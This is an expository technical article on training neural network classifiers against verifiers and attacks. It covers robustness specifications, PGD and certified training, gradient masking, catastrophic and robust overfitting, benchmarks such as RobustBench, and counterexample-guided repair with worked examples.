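# Training neural networks against a verifier, and the risk of overfitting the checker

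## What does it mean to train a neural network against a verifier?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by reducing a measure of error, the loss, on a collection of examples. Ordinary testing then runs the trained network on fresh examples and counts the mistakes. In neural network verification, a program called a verifier uses the weights to try to prove that a stated property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in some region. Training against a verifier means using the verifier's output during training, so that the weights shift towards values that make the proof succeed.

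Researchers train against a verifier because networks from ordinary training are usually hard to verify, even where they behave well. But a check may stop being a good measure once it is also a training target. A network overfits the checker when it passes because of something specific to the check, without having the property the check is meant to establish.

### Adversarial examples and the robustness specification

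Most of this work concerns one property, robustness to adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they used an optimisation procedure to make barely visible changes to images until a classifier gave the wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that the network labels correctly until it is altered in a way a person can't see. Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs as low-probability pockets that are hard to find by sampling at random around an image, which makes random testing a poor way to look for them.

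A program needs a precise condition to check. Let x₀ be an image with correct label y, and let f_j(x) be the score that the network gives to class j, so that the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Let ε, the perturbation radius, be the largest change allowed to any single pixel. Local robustness, in the form that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and many others use, then requires that:

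for all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and for all j ≠ y:  f_y(x′) > f_j(x′)

The L-infinity norm, ‖·‖∞, measures the largest change to any one pixel. A counterexample is an x′ inside the region for which some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

Verifiers usually work with an equivalent statement about a single number. The margin at x′ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, and the network is robust around x₀ exactly when the smallest margin in the region is positive. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2019) shows that the same approach works for any property that combines linear inequalities on the outputs using "and" and "or". Such a property can be encoded as a few extra layers at the end of the network, so that verification amounts to finding the sign of the new output's minimum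 over the region. If the minimum is positive, the property holds, and the size of the minimum measures how far it is from being violated. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

Images are the most common case, but not the only one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote specifications for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, such as the requirement that the network always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. That condition comes fairly directly from what the designers want. For images, the designers want the label to stay the same when a change is too small for a person to notice, but Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, point out that "imperceptible" is difficult to define formally and that a limit on the L-infinity norm is a commonly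 used proxy. The image specification also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so proofs for a thousand test images still leave the space between those neighbourhoods unexamined.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned robustness into a training objective. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L over examples. Their version lets an adversary alter each example first, by some perturbation δ, and minimises the loss that remains:

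min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

The inner maximisation is the problem of attacking a given network, and the outer minimisation is that of training one to withstand the attack. If the worst-case loss is small enough, no perturbation in the region can cause a large loss. But no efficient method computes the inner maximum exactly for networks of realistic size, so practical methods use a substitute.

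An attack supplies one stand-in. It returns a particular altered image x_adv from inside the region, and the loss at one point of a region cannot exceed the maximum over the region. The other stand-in comes from a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can produce. The worst value in the larger set is at least as bad as the true worst case. Writing L_ver for the loss computed that way, the true quantity lies between the two:

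L(θ, x_adv, y)  ≤  max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)  ≤  L_ver

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, while certified training minimises the right-hand side or a close substitute for it. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the choice matters because optimisation exploits gaps between the objective and the true worst-case loss. If the attack works badly for some setting of the weights, the left-hand side is misleadingly low there, and minimising it draws the weights towards such settings. Minimising an upper bound tends to move the weights away from settings where the bound is loose, because the objective is too high there.

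Minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, L_ver, is safer in one respect, because a low upper bound guarantees a low worst-case loss. But training can lower L_ver either by improving the network's worst behaviour or by reshaping the network so that the same behaviour is easier to bound, and the objective has no term that distinguishes the two.

### What attacks and verifiers can establish

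The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at some point in the region and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back inside the region if the step has left it, and repeats. If it finds an input that the network mislabels, the network is not robust in that region. If it finds none, there may be no such input, or the search may have stopped at a local maximum of the loss.

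A verifier may answer "proved", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never answers "proved" when a counterexample exists, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Neither quality is worth much alone: a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound, and one that always answered "proved" would be complete. (The literature is not uniform here. Bunel and colleagues class methods that can only refute properties, as attacks do, as "unsound" algorithms, a label that fits only if someone treats a failed search as a proof.)

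Incomplete verifiers are fast because they use relaxations. In the networks that most of this work studies, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Weighted sums are easy to bound, but the ReLU's bend at zero makes the whole network hard to bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the relaxation that takes the least computation, carries only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from layer to layer. A linear relaxation instead encloses each bend between two straight lines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a verifier combines these lines backwards from the output to the input. The result is one linear function of the input that lies below the network's output everywhere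 in the region, and its minimum over a box can be computed with simple arithmetic. If that minimum is positive, the network's true minimum is positive too. If it is negative, the relaxation may just be too loose, so the verifier returns "unknown".

Complete verifiers remove the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. Each case fixes every ReLU as active (passing its input through) or inactive (returning zero), which makes the whole network linear, so a linear program can check it. But n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ cases, and Katz and colleagues note that enumerating them is practical only for very small networks.

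Verifiers usually avoid most of the enumeration by using branch and bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the proof is done. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two, either by cutting the input region or by fixing one ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other. It then bounds each part, discards any with a positive lower bound, since they can't contain a counterexample, and splits the rest again. Smaller parts have tighter relaxations because more ReLUs stay on one side of their bend. The loop ends when no parts remain or the verifier finds an actual counterexample. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier complete verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of this scheme.

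α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, typically runs PGD first, then a single pass of linear bounds, and uses branch and bound only if both are inconclusive. It also has a time limit, so it returns "unknown" on hard problems even though it is complete in theory.

### Why exact verification is hard

The time limits reflect the difficulty of the problem itself, not just slow software. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given specification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every correct "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems efficiently in all cases.

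Their argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause offers three alternatives. Represent true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. Negation is 1 − q. Add up the results for all the clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network's output can reach that number would solve 3-SAT quickly too.

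*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the published proof. The constraint meant to hold the network's real-valued inputs near 0 or 1 also allows 0.5, and the argument that a counterexample is quick to check failed to rule out counterexamples with unmanageably many digits. Sälzer and Lange avoid the ‌second problem by using a list of the active ReLUs as the certificate, which leaves only a linear program to solve. Their proof shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, since the problem takes only polynomial time when their number is bounded. It also shows that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

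Verification can be hard even when a network has few inputs. Simple enumeration can answer a basic question about the sign of a ReLU network's output in a time whose exponent is (ℓ − 1)d, for ℓ layers and d inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the hardness of 3-SAT. All of these are worst-case results, so they leave open whether the networks people actually train are hard to verify. Certified training aims to produce networks that are not hard to verify.

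### A worked example

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show what such an attempt can change. Take

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x) + 0.1,  for x between −1 and 1,

and suppose that the specification is f(x) > 0. The two ReLU terms cancel, so the output is 0.1 everywhere and the property holds.

IBP does not account for the cancellation because it bounds each ReLU separately, even though both depend on the same x. Each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so IBP's lower bound takes the first as 0 and the second as 1, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9.

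A linear relaxation retains part of the connection. Over this range the line (x + 1)/2 lies on or above the ReLU, and any line s·x with slope s between 0 and 1 lies on or below it. Bounding the first term from below and the second from above gives

f(x) ≥ s·x − (x + 1)/2 + 0.1.

The best choice is s = 1/2, which cancels the terms in x and gives a bound of −0.4. Using several lower lines at once does not improve the bound, because at x = 0 the relaxation still permits the first ReLU to be 0 and the second to be 1/2. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) discusses this limit as the single-neuron convex barrier, which affects every method that relaxes ReLUs one at a time. A relaxation that treats the two neurons jointly could represent that they are equal.

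Splitting at x = 0 makes the linear bounds exact, because both ReLUs are zero on the left half and equal x on the right. Both halves then give a bound of 0.1. The split helps plain IBP much less, since it still gives −0.9 on the right half. There, IBP gives a piece of width w the bound 0.1 − w, so it needs more than ten pieces between 0 and 1 to prove the property.

The alternative is to leave the verifier alone and change the network. Put a weight c on both ReLU terms, so that f(x) = c·relu(x) − c·relu(x) + 0.1. The function is the same for every c, but the bounds are not:

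| Weight c | IBP | Best linear relaxation | Linear relaxation after splitting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training that raises the IBP bound will push c towards zero. At c = 0, both ReLU paths are gone, IBP is exact, and it proves the property, although the network's behaviour has not changed at any input. At c = 0.15, the linear relaxation proves the property but IBP does not.

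*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a similar pair of networks for a function that falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. IBP computes the correct range for one of them and a range from 0 to 1.5 for the other. The paper also proves that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function with IBP bounds that are within that tolerance of the true range on every box. Accuracy and easy proofs are therefore compatible in principle. The theorem does not bound the size of a network that training could find, or provide a method for training one.

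### Counterexamples and bounds as feedback

A checker can return two sorts of information to the training procedure. One is a counterexample, which is added to the training data with its correct label. Szegedy and colleagues proposed feeding adversarial examples back into training, and in adversarial training an attack finds them. In counterexample-guided training, a verifier finds the counterexamples, and checking and retraining repeat until it finds no more. A counterexample always shows a real fault, but only at one point, and the retrained network may still fail at a nearby point. The method also has no counterexample to train on when the verifier returns "unknown". For the toy network with c = 1, IBP returns no proof, and no counterexample exists.

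The other kind of feedback is a bound, which covers the whole region. Because a relaxation consists of ordinary arithmetic on the weights, the training procedure can calculate how each weight affects the bound. Li and colleagues describe a loss equal to how far the lower bound falls below zero, so the loss is zero once the verifier has a proof. If training cannot bring the loss to zero, they split the region and train on the parts. A bound provides feedback even when the verifier returns "unknown". But part of the shortfall may come from looseness in the relaxation, and training will reduce that part as readily as the part caused by a real weakness in the network.

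The two can also work together, with counterexamples as an added guard on a loss built from bounds. In either case a good final result can mislead in five ways:

1. The search missed the counterexample: the network still fails somewhere in the region but the attack does not find the input, a gap between true and measured risk that Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call obscurity to an adversary.
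2. The network became easy for one verifier to prove: training tightened that verifier's bounds, as shrinking c does above, and although a sound proof still holds, a higher score need not mean greater robustness.
3. The certificate is false: the verifier answers "proved" although a counterexample exists, for instance because of a programming error or because the computer rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact.
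4. The specification is wrong: the proof is correct, but the stated condition leaves out inputs or behaviour that people care about.
5. The method was tuned to the benchmark: researchers adjusted its settings to do well on particular datasets, radii and trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, and the advantage may not carry over to others.

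## Does training on counterexamples found by attacks give real robustness?

Adversarial training uses an attack to find the counterexamples that the network trains on, and researchers then usually run another attack to measure how robust the network has become. A network can therefore score well because both attacks miss the same counterexamples. This has happened to many proposed defences, though not to any large extent to networks trained with a careful version of PGD. The robustness of those networks is still partial and has not been proven.

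### How adversarial training works

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out the standard method as a short algorithm. For each training image x with label y:

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ, either zero or a random change to each pixel between −ε and ε.
2. Run N steps of PGD from there, changing every pixel by a fixed amount α at each step.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss at x + δ, instead of at x.

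In symbols, with η for the size of the weight update and "clip" for the projection, which cuts any change larger than ε back to ε:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε),  N times

θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

Each attack step needs its own gradient computation, so training takes roughly N times as long as usual. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. (Other papers write the same radius as 8/255.)

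An attacker can also run PGD from several random starting points and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues did not use these restarts in training, because each image gets a new starting point every time it is reused. Restarts matter more in testing. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network scored 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points.

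Step 3 treats δ as fixed, although changing the weights may also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that following the gradient at δ still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and δ maximises it exactly. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, but the justification for fixing δ depends on PGD coming close to the maximum.

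### What PGD training achieved

Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to finding the maximum loss by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients, but accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

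Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell to 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. On CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

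Uesato and colleagues then looked for counterexamples that PGD had missed, using an attack called SPSA. SPSA estimates gradients by comparing the network's outputs at pairs of nearby points, so it doesn't need to compute them directly. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, it found counterexamples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of images.

For a more decisive check, Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and then computed their exact robustness at ε = 0.1 with mixed-integer linear programming, a complete verification method. The PGD-trained network had 97.66% accuracy under PGD and 96.7% verified accuracy, so PGD overstated its robustness by about one percentage point. The test was fairly easy because it used digits, small networks and a third of the training radius. Exact verification was too slow to be practical at ε = 0.3 or on networks for larger images.

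### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when counterexamples exist but the gradient does not lead towards them. An attack that follows the gradient then misses them, which makes the network look more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed without proof to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

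In these cases the designers had added something that interferes with gradients. It might be a step with no useful derivative, a random element, or a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The table gives one example with a step that has no useful derivative, one with a very long computation, a later one with an erratic gradient, and plain PGD training for comparison. All four rows are for CIFAR-10 with ε at or very near 8/255.

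| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 75% | 10% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| PGD adversarial training | 47% | just under 47% |

Thermometer encoding replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes in brightness leave the row unchanged, and ordinary gradient steps are impossible, so the designers trained and tested their network with their own attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. Under their attack, the network did worse than PGD training with no encoding, because it had adapted only to the weaker attack. The original results had already suggested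 that the designers' attack was weak. It had full access to the defended network and should have been stronger than counterexamples made for a different network, but it left accuracy at 80%, while those counterexamples cut it to 67%.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to make an image more typical of the training data before classifying it. Gradients vanish in that long computation, but Uesato and colleagues could attack the whole system with SPSA.

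The third defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient at any point is accurate only very close to that point. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, which recovered the overall slope of the loss (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

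Tramèr and colleagues circumvented that defence and twelve others. Nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, but these fell short for mundane reasons, such as too few steps or a loss function that could reach its maximum without causing a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining a defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the training attack can't reliably find counterexamples, the network will not resist a stronger attack that finds them reliably.

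### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also learn to defeat an attack without any special component. PGD takes a lot of computation, so researchers have often tried to train on single-step FGSM examples instead. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large radii, networks trained this way overfit to the FGSM examples and had no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues later showed that the change is abrupt. Within a couple of passes through the data, a reasonably robust network can drop to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on its own training images, while still doing well against FGSM. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

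A network can pass the one-step test and fail the multi-step one if its errors lie inside the permitted region rather than at the edge. Suppose that, in the direction of the gradient, the margin is 1 at the original image, −1 halfway to the edge, and 1 again at the edge. FGSM jumps straight to the edge, where the label is correct. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can find the error in between. Wong and colleagues found evidence of something similar in real networks. The perturbations that PGD found tended to lie further inside the region on a collapsed network than on a robust one.

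Small changes to the training attack decide whether the collapse happens. These are the results of Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from zero, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
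| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two collapsed networks have some of the highest clean accuracies in the table, so neither ordinary testing nor an FGSM test reveals the collapse. To detect it with little compute, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each pass through the data, and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped.

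The random start made one-step training competitive with the PGD run while taking roughly 12 minutes instead of 69. But it only partly prevented the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delays the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that it fails at larger radii.

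Researchers also disagreed about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM from zero shows the network too narrow a range of perturbations, since it changes each pixel by exactly ε or not at all. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* instead attributes the benefit to smaller perturbations. With d pixels, the perturbation from FGSM has Euclidean length ε√d, and a random start makes it shorter on average. A single gradient step treats the loss as approximately linear, which is more accurate over a shorter distance. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that the random start helps because it lets training recover after a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM from zero also produced a robust network if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

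Later fixes include GradAlign, which makes the single step more reliable by keeping the gradients at the original and perturbed images similar, and N-FGSM, which uses a larger random perturbation and leaves out the projection. Other methods learn a good starting point or take one from earlier passes through the data. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these methods and says they still do not adequately explain the mechanism.

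### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting sounds similar but has a different cause. The attack works, and the network does learn to resist it on the training images, but as training continues this resistance carries over less and less to new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. They contrast this with ordinary deep learning, where long training does surprisingly little harm.

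*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a typical example, in which a medium-sized image network trains on 10-step PGD attacks. Its accuracy on test images under a 20-step attack jumps at epoch 100, when the size of the weight updates first drops, then declines as training continues.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from near the peak. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, which limited the whole perturbation to a Euclidean length of 128/255, early stopping reduced the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues found that, with early stopping, the original PGD method matched the best methods of the time. Some methods published as improvements on PGD may therefore have gained little beyond what early stopping would have given.

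Robust overfitting is easy to tell from the failures that exploit the attack. A stronger attack on the training images exposes gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting appears when the same attack runs on new images, and strengthening the attack doesn't cure it. It is ordinary overfitting to the data rather than to the checker.

### Stronger attacks and a common benchmark

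Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with access.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation radius does not help the attacker.

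They warned that the signs might not cover every case, but researchers commonly came to treat passing all five tests as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Automated detection is also imperfect. The detector in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 64% to 100%.

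A second response was to standardise the attack. AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Some use gradients and the rest only query the network's outputs, so a defence that blocks one kind of attack may still fail against another. *RobustBench*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defences. It cites a large study in which AutoAttack almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

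Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so they would regard any fixed set of attacks as insufficient. No single attack of theirs would have worked on all thirteen defences. *RobustBench* partly addresses this by excluding some kinds of defence known to hinder standard attacks, such as classifiers with zero gradients, and by inviting outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that new defences do not over-adapt to AutoAttack. An AutoAttack score is therefore good evidence of robustness for an ordinary network with adversarial training, but weaker evidence for one with an unusual component.

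*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard had 98 models for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, none published after 2024, with an average accuracy of 53.44% under AutoAttack. The best model had 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, 30 models averaged 46.69% under attack at ε = 4/255.

Robust models also tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, a loss the leaderboard does not show directly. Bunzel compared each CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on these images. The top model is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier.

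The top entry comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a robust network after training by suppressing small variations in its internal features. This kind of step can flatten gradients, so it is a natural target for adaptive attacks. The model scored 78.21% under 50 steps of PGD, about three points more than under AutoAttack. The gap is modest compared with the collapses of 2018 and 2020, but large enough to reorder closely ranked models.

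### How well attack-trained networks have held up

The leading networks have also been tested against at least one strong attack that came after AutoAttack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes BETA, a separately designed attack, and runs it on models including the top ones on *RobustBench*, where it matched AutoAttack. If the models' scores had depended on some peculiarity of AutoAttack, a different attack of similar strength would probably have found many more counterexamples. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews a decade of broken defences, likewise concludes that adversarial training "remains empirically robust".

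This record is fairly strong evidence that training on counterexamples gives real robustness to the kind and size of perturbation used in training. Nearly a decade of new attacks has lowered the measured robustness of PGD-trained networks by a few percentage points, but has removed most or all of the apparent robustness of many alternatives. Attacks still find many confirmed counterexamples, however. The top CIFAR-10 model mislabels about 6% of test images before any attack, and AutoAttack finds counterexamples for another 18%.

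Robustness to one kind of perturbation does not fully extend to others. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on L-infinity perturbations gives only limited robustness under other measures of distance. *Auto-ART* tested ten *RobustBench* models under several norms and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that adversarial training scales poorly with model size.

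Agreement between attacks also does not prove that a network is robust. BETA and PGD both follow gradients, so they could miss the same counterexamples. Gradient-free attacks reduce this risk, but they can also fail, and one can build a network with a planted counterexample that strong attacks miss. Exact verification could settle the question, but Wong and colleagues managed it only for small networks at a small radius.

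One reason for certified training is that PGD training gives no guarantee of robustness, a contrast Kaulen and colleagues draw. Another is that earlier defences have been broken. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that alter one small square of an image. They found that a published defence's accuracy fell from 78% to 14% once the attack accounted for the defence's preprocessing step, and responded by training networks against a provable bound.

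## What happens when a complete verifier supplies the counterexamples?

Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, whereas an attack can miss one. Training on the counterexamples can therefore continue until the verifier proves that none remain. But training may never reach that point, and correcting the counterexamples may make the network worse at other things it did well.

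### The loop

The method comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications, where its name is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). It keeps a finite set of sample inputs and repeats these steps:

1. Train the network until it satisfies the specification at every sample.
2. Run the verifier on the whole region.
3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, add it to the samples and go back to step 1. If it proves the specification, stop.

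Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, treat repair as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each input in the region. Each round solves an easier problem with only the constraints for the counterexamples found so far. If the loop stops, the last network is optimal for the full problem, because it is the best of the networks that satisfy those constraints and it also satisfies all the others.

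It is harder to guarantee that the loop stops. In program synthesis, the known guarantees apply when there are finitely many possible inputs. Every counterexample is new, because the current program already handles all the samples collected so far, so the supply eventually runs out. This argument doesn't apply to a neural network whose inputs are real numbers, because even a small region contains infinitely many inputs.

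### A loop that never finishes

Fitting a straight line shows how this can go wrong even with a perfect verifier. The line f(x) = ax + b must lie on or above the curve x(1 − x) for every x from 0 to 1, while keeping the area under it, a/2 + b, as small as possible. Training starts with samples at x = 0 and x = 1, and the verifier always returns the point where the line is furthest below the curve. When several lines tie for the least area, training picks the one with the largest slope a.

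| Fit | Line | Counterexample | Violation there | Violation with a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.5x | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0525 |
| 3 | 0.25x + 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.0156 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | 0.125x + 0.1875 | 0.4375 | 0.0039 | none |

The correct answer is the horizontal line f(x) = 0.25, which touches the curve at its peak. From the second fit onwards, the line passes through that peak, so the area under it is correct and only its slope is wrong. A line through the peak with slope a has its largest violation at x = 0.5 − a/2, where it falls below the curve by a²/4. Adding that point to the samples halves the slope, which divides the largest violation by four. After n fits the largest violation is 4⁻ⁿ, which is about a millionth after ten fits but never reaches zero.

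If training broke ties by picking the flattest line, the loop would stop at the second fit, but nothing in the samples favours that choice. Gradient descent on a network also arrives at one of many solutions that fit the samples equally well.

A margin solves the problem without relying on luck. Suppose the line must lie at least 0.01 above the curve at every sample. Each line in the table then moves up by 0.01. The fourth line was at most 0.0039 too low, so it now lies above the curve everywhere, and the loop stops there with an area of 0.26 instead of 0.25.

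### What to add to the training data

The counterexamples in the table also cluster, each one closer to 0.5 than the last. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, warn that adding only one or two counterexamples at a time can make a network overfit each of them, which often leads to a long run of counterexamples close to one another. A flexible network can correct its output at a single point by changing it sharply just around that point. It has then memorised the last counterexample, and the verifier finds the next one a short distance away.

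To remedy this, they add 20 random points from the neighbourhood of each counterexample to the training data. These points need not be counterexamples, and they can't make the final result unsound, because the verifier still has to prove the specification. They also build a margin of 0.01 into the loss. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, likewise sample nearby points, and they make the weight updates 50 times smaller during retraining so that the network does not overfit the new data.

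Another approach keeps the original loss and adds a penalty for each counterexample. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, define a satisfaction function f_sat, which is negative exactly when an input violates the specification. They then train the weights θ to minimise

original loss(θ) + sum over i of μᵢ · max(0, −f_sat(θ, xᵢ))

where the xᵢ are the counterexamples and each μᵢ starts at 1. If a counterexample survives a round of training, its μᵢ doubles. The penalty vanishes once the network is correct at that point, so it does not push the network further than necessary, and the original loss keeps pulling it towards its ordinary task. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also found that repairs succeeded more often when they let the search run on to a severe violation instead of stopping at the first one.

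### When the loop must stop

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always ends for some simple models. If the constraint is linear in the input and the region is a polytope (a shape with flat sides, such as a box), the worst violation always occurs at a corner. There are finitely many corners, so the counterexamples run out. The same argument covers a single ReLU neuron or a linear classifier on a box, if the verifier returns a corner whenever one ties for the worst violation. Neither theorem covers the line-fitting example, because x(1 − x) is curved, so the worst violation is in the interior, where it can move a little each time.

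They also prove that the loop can run forever if the input region is unbounded, by constructing a network whose counterexamples move off towards infinity. Even on a bounded region, it can run forever if the verifier may return any counterexample instead of the worst one. In their example, a network with a single weight θ outputs θ − x, which must be at least zero for every x from 0 to 1. Training picks the smallest θ that meets this requirement at the sampled points. The worst counterexample is x = 1, and adding it gives θ = 1, which solves the problem. But a verifier could instead return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each is a real counterexample, but θ never gets past 1/2.

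These results leave open the case that matters most in practice, which is a whole neural network on a bounded region with worst-case counterexamples. The worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move when the weights change, so counting corners no longer helps.

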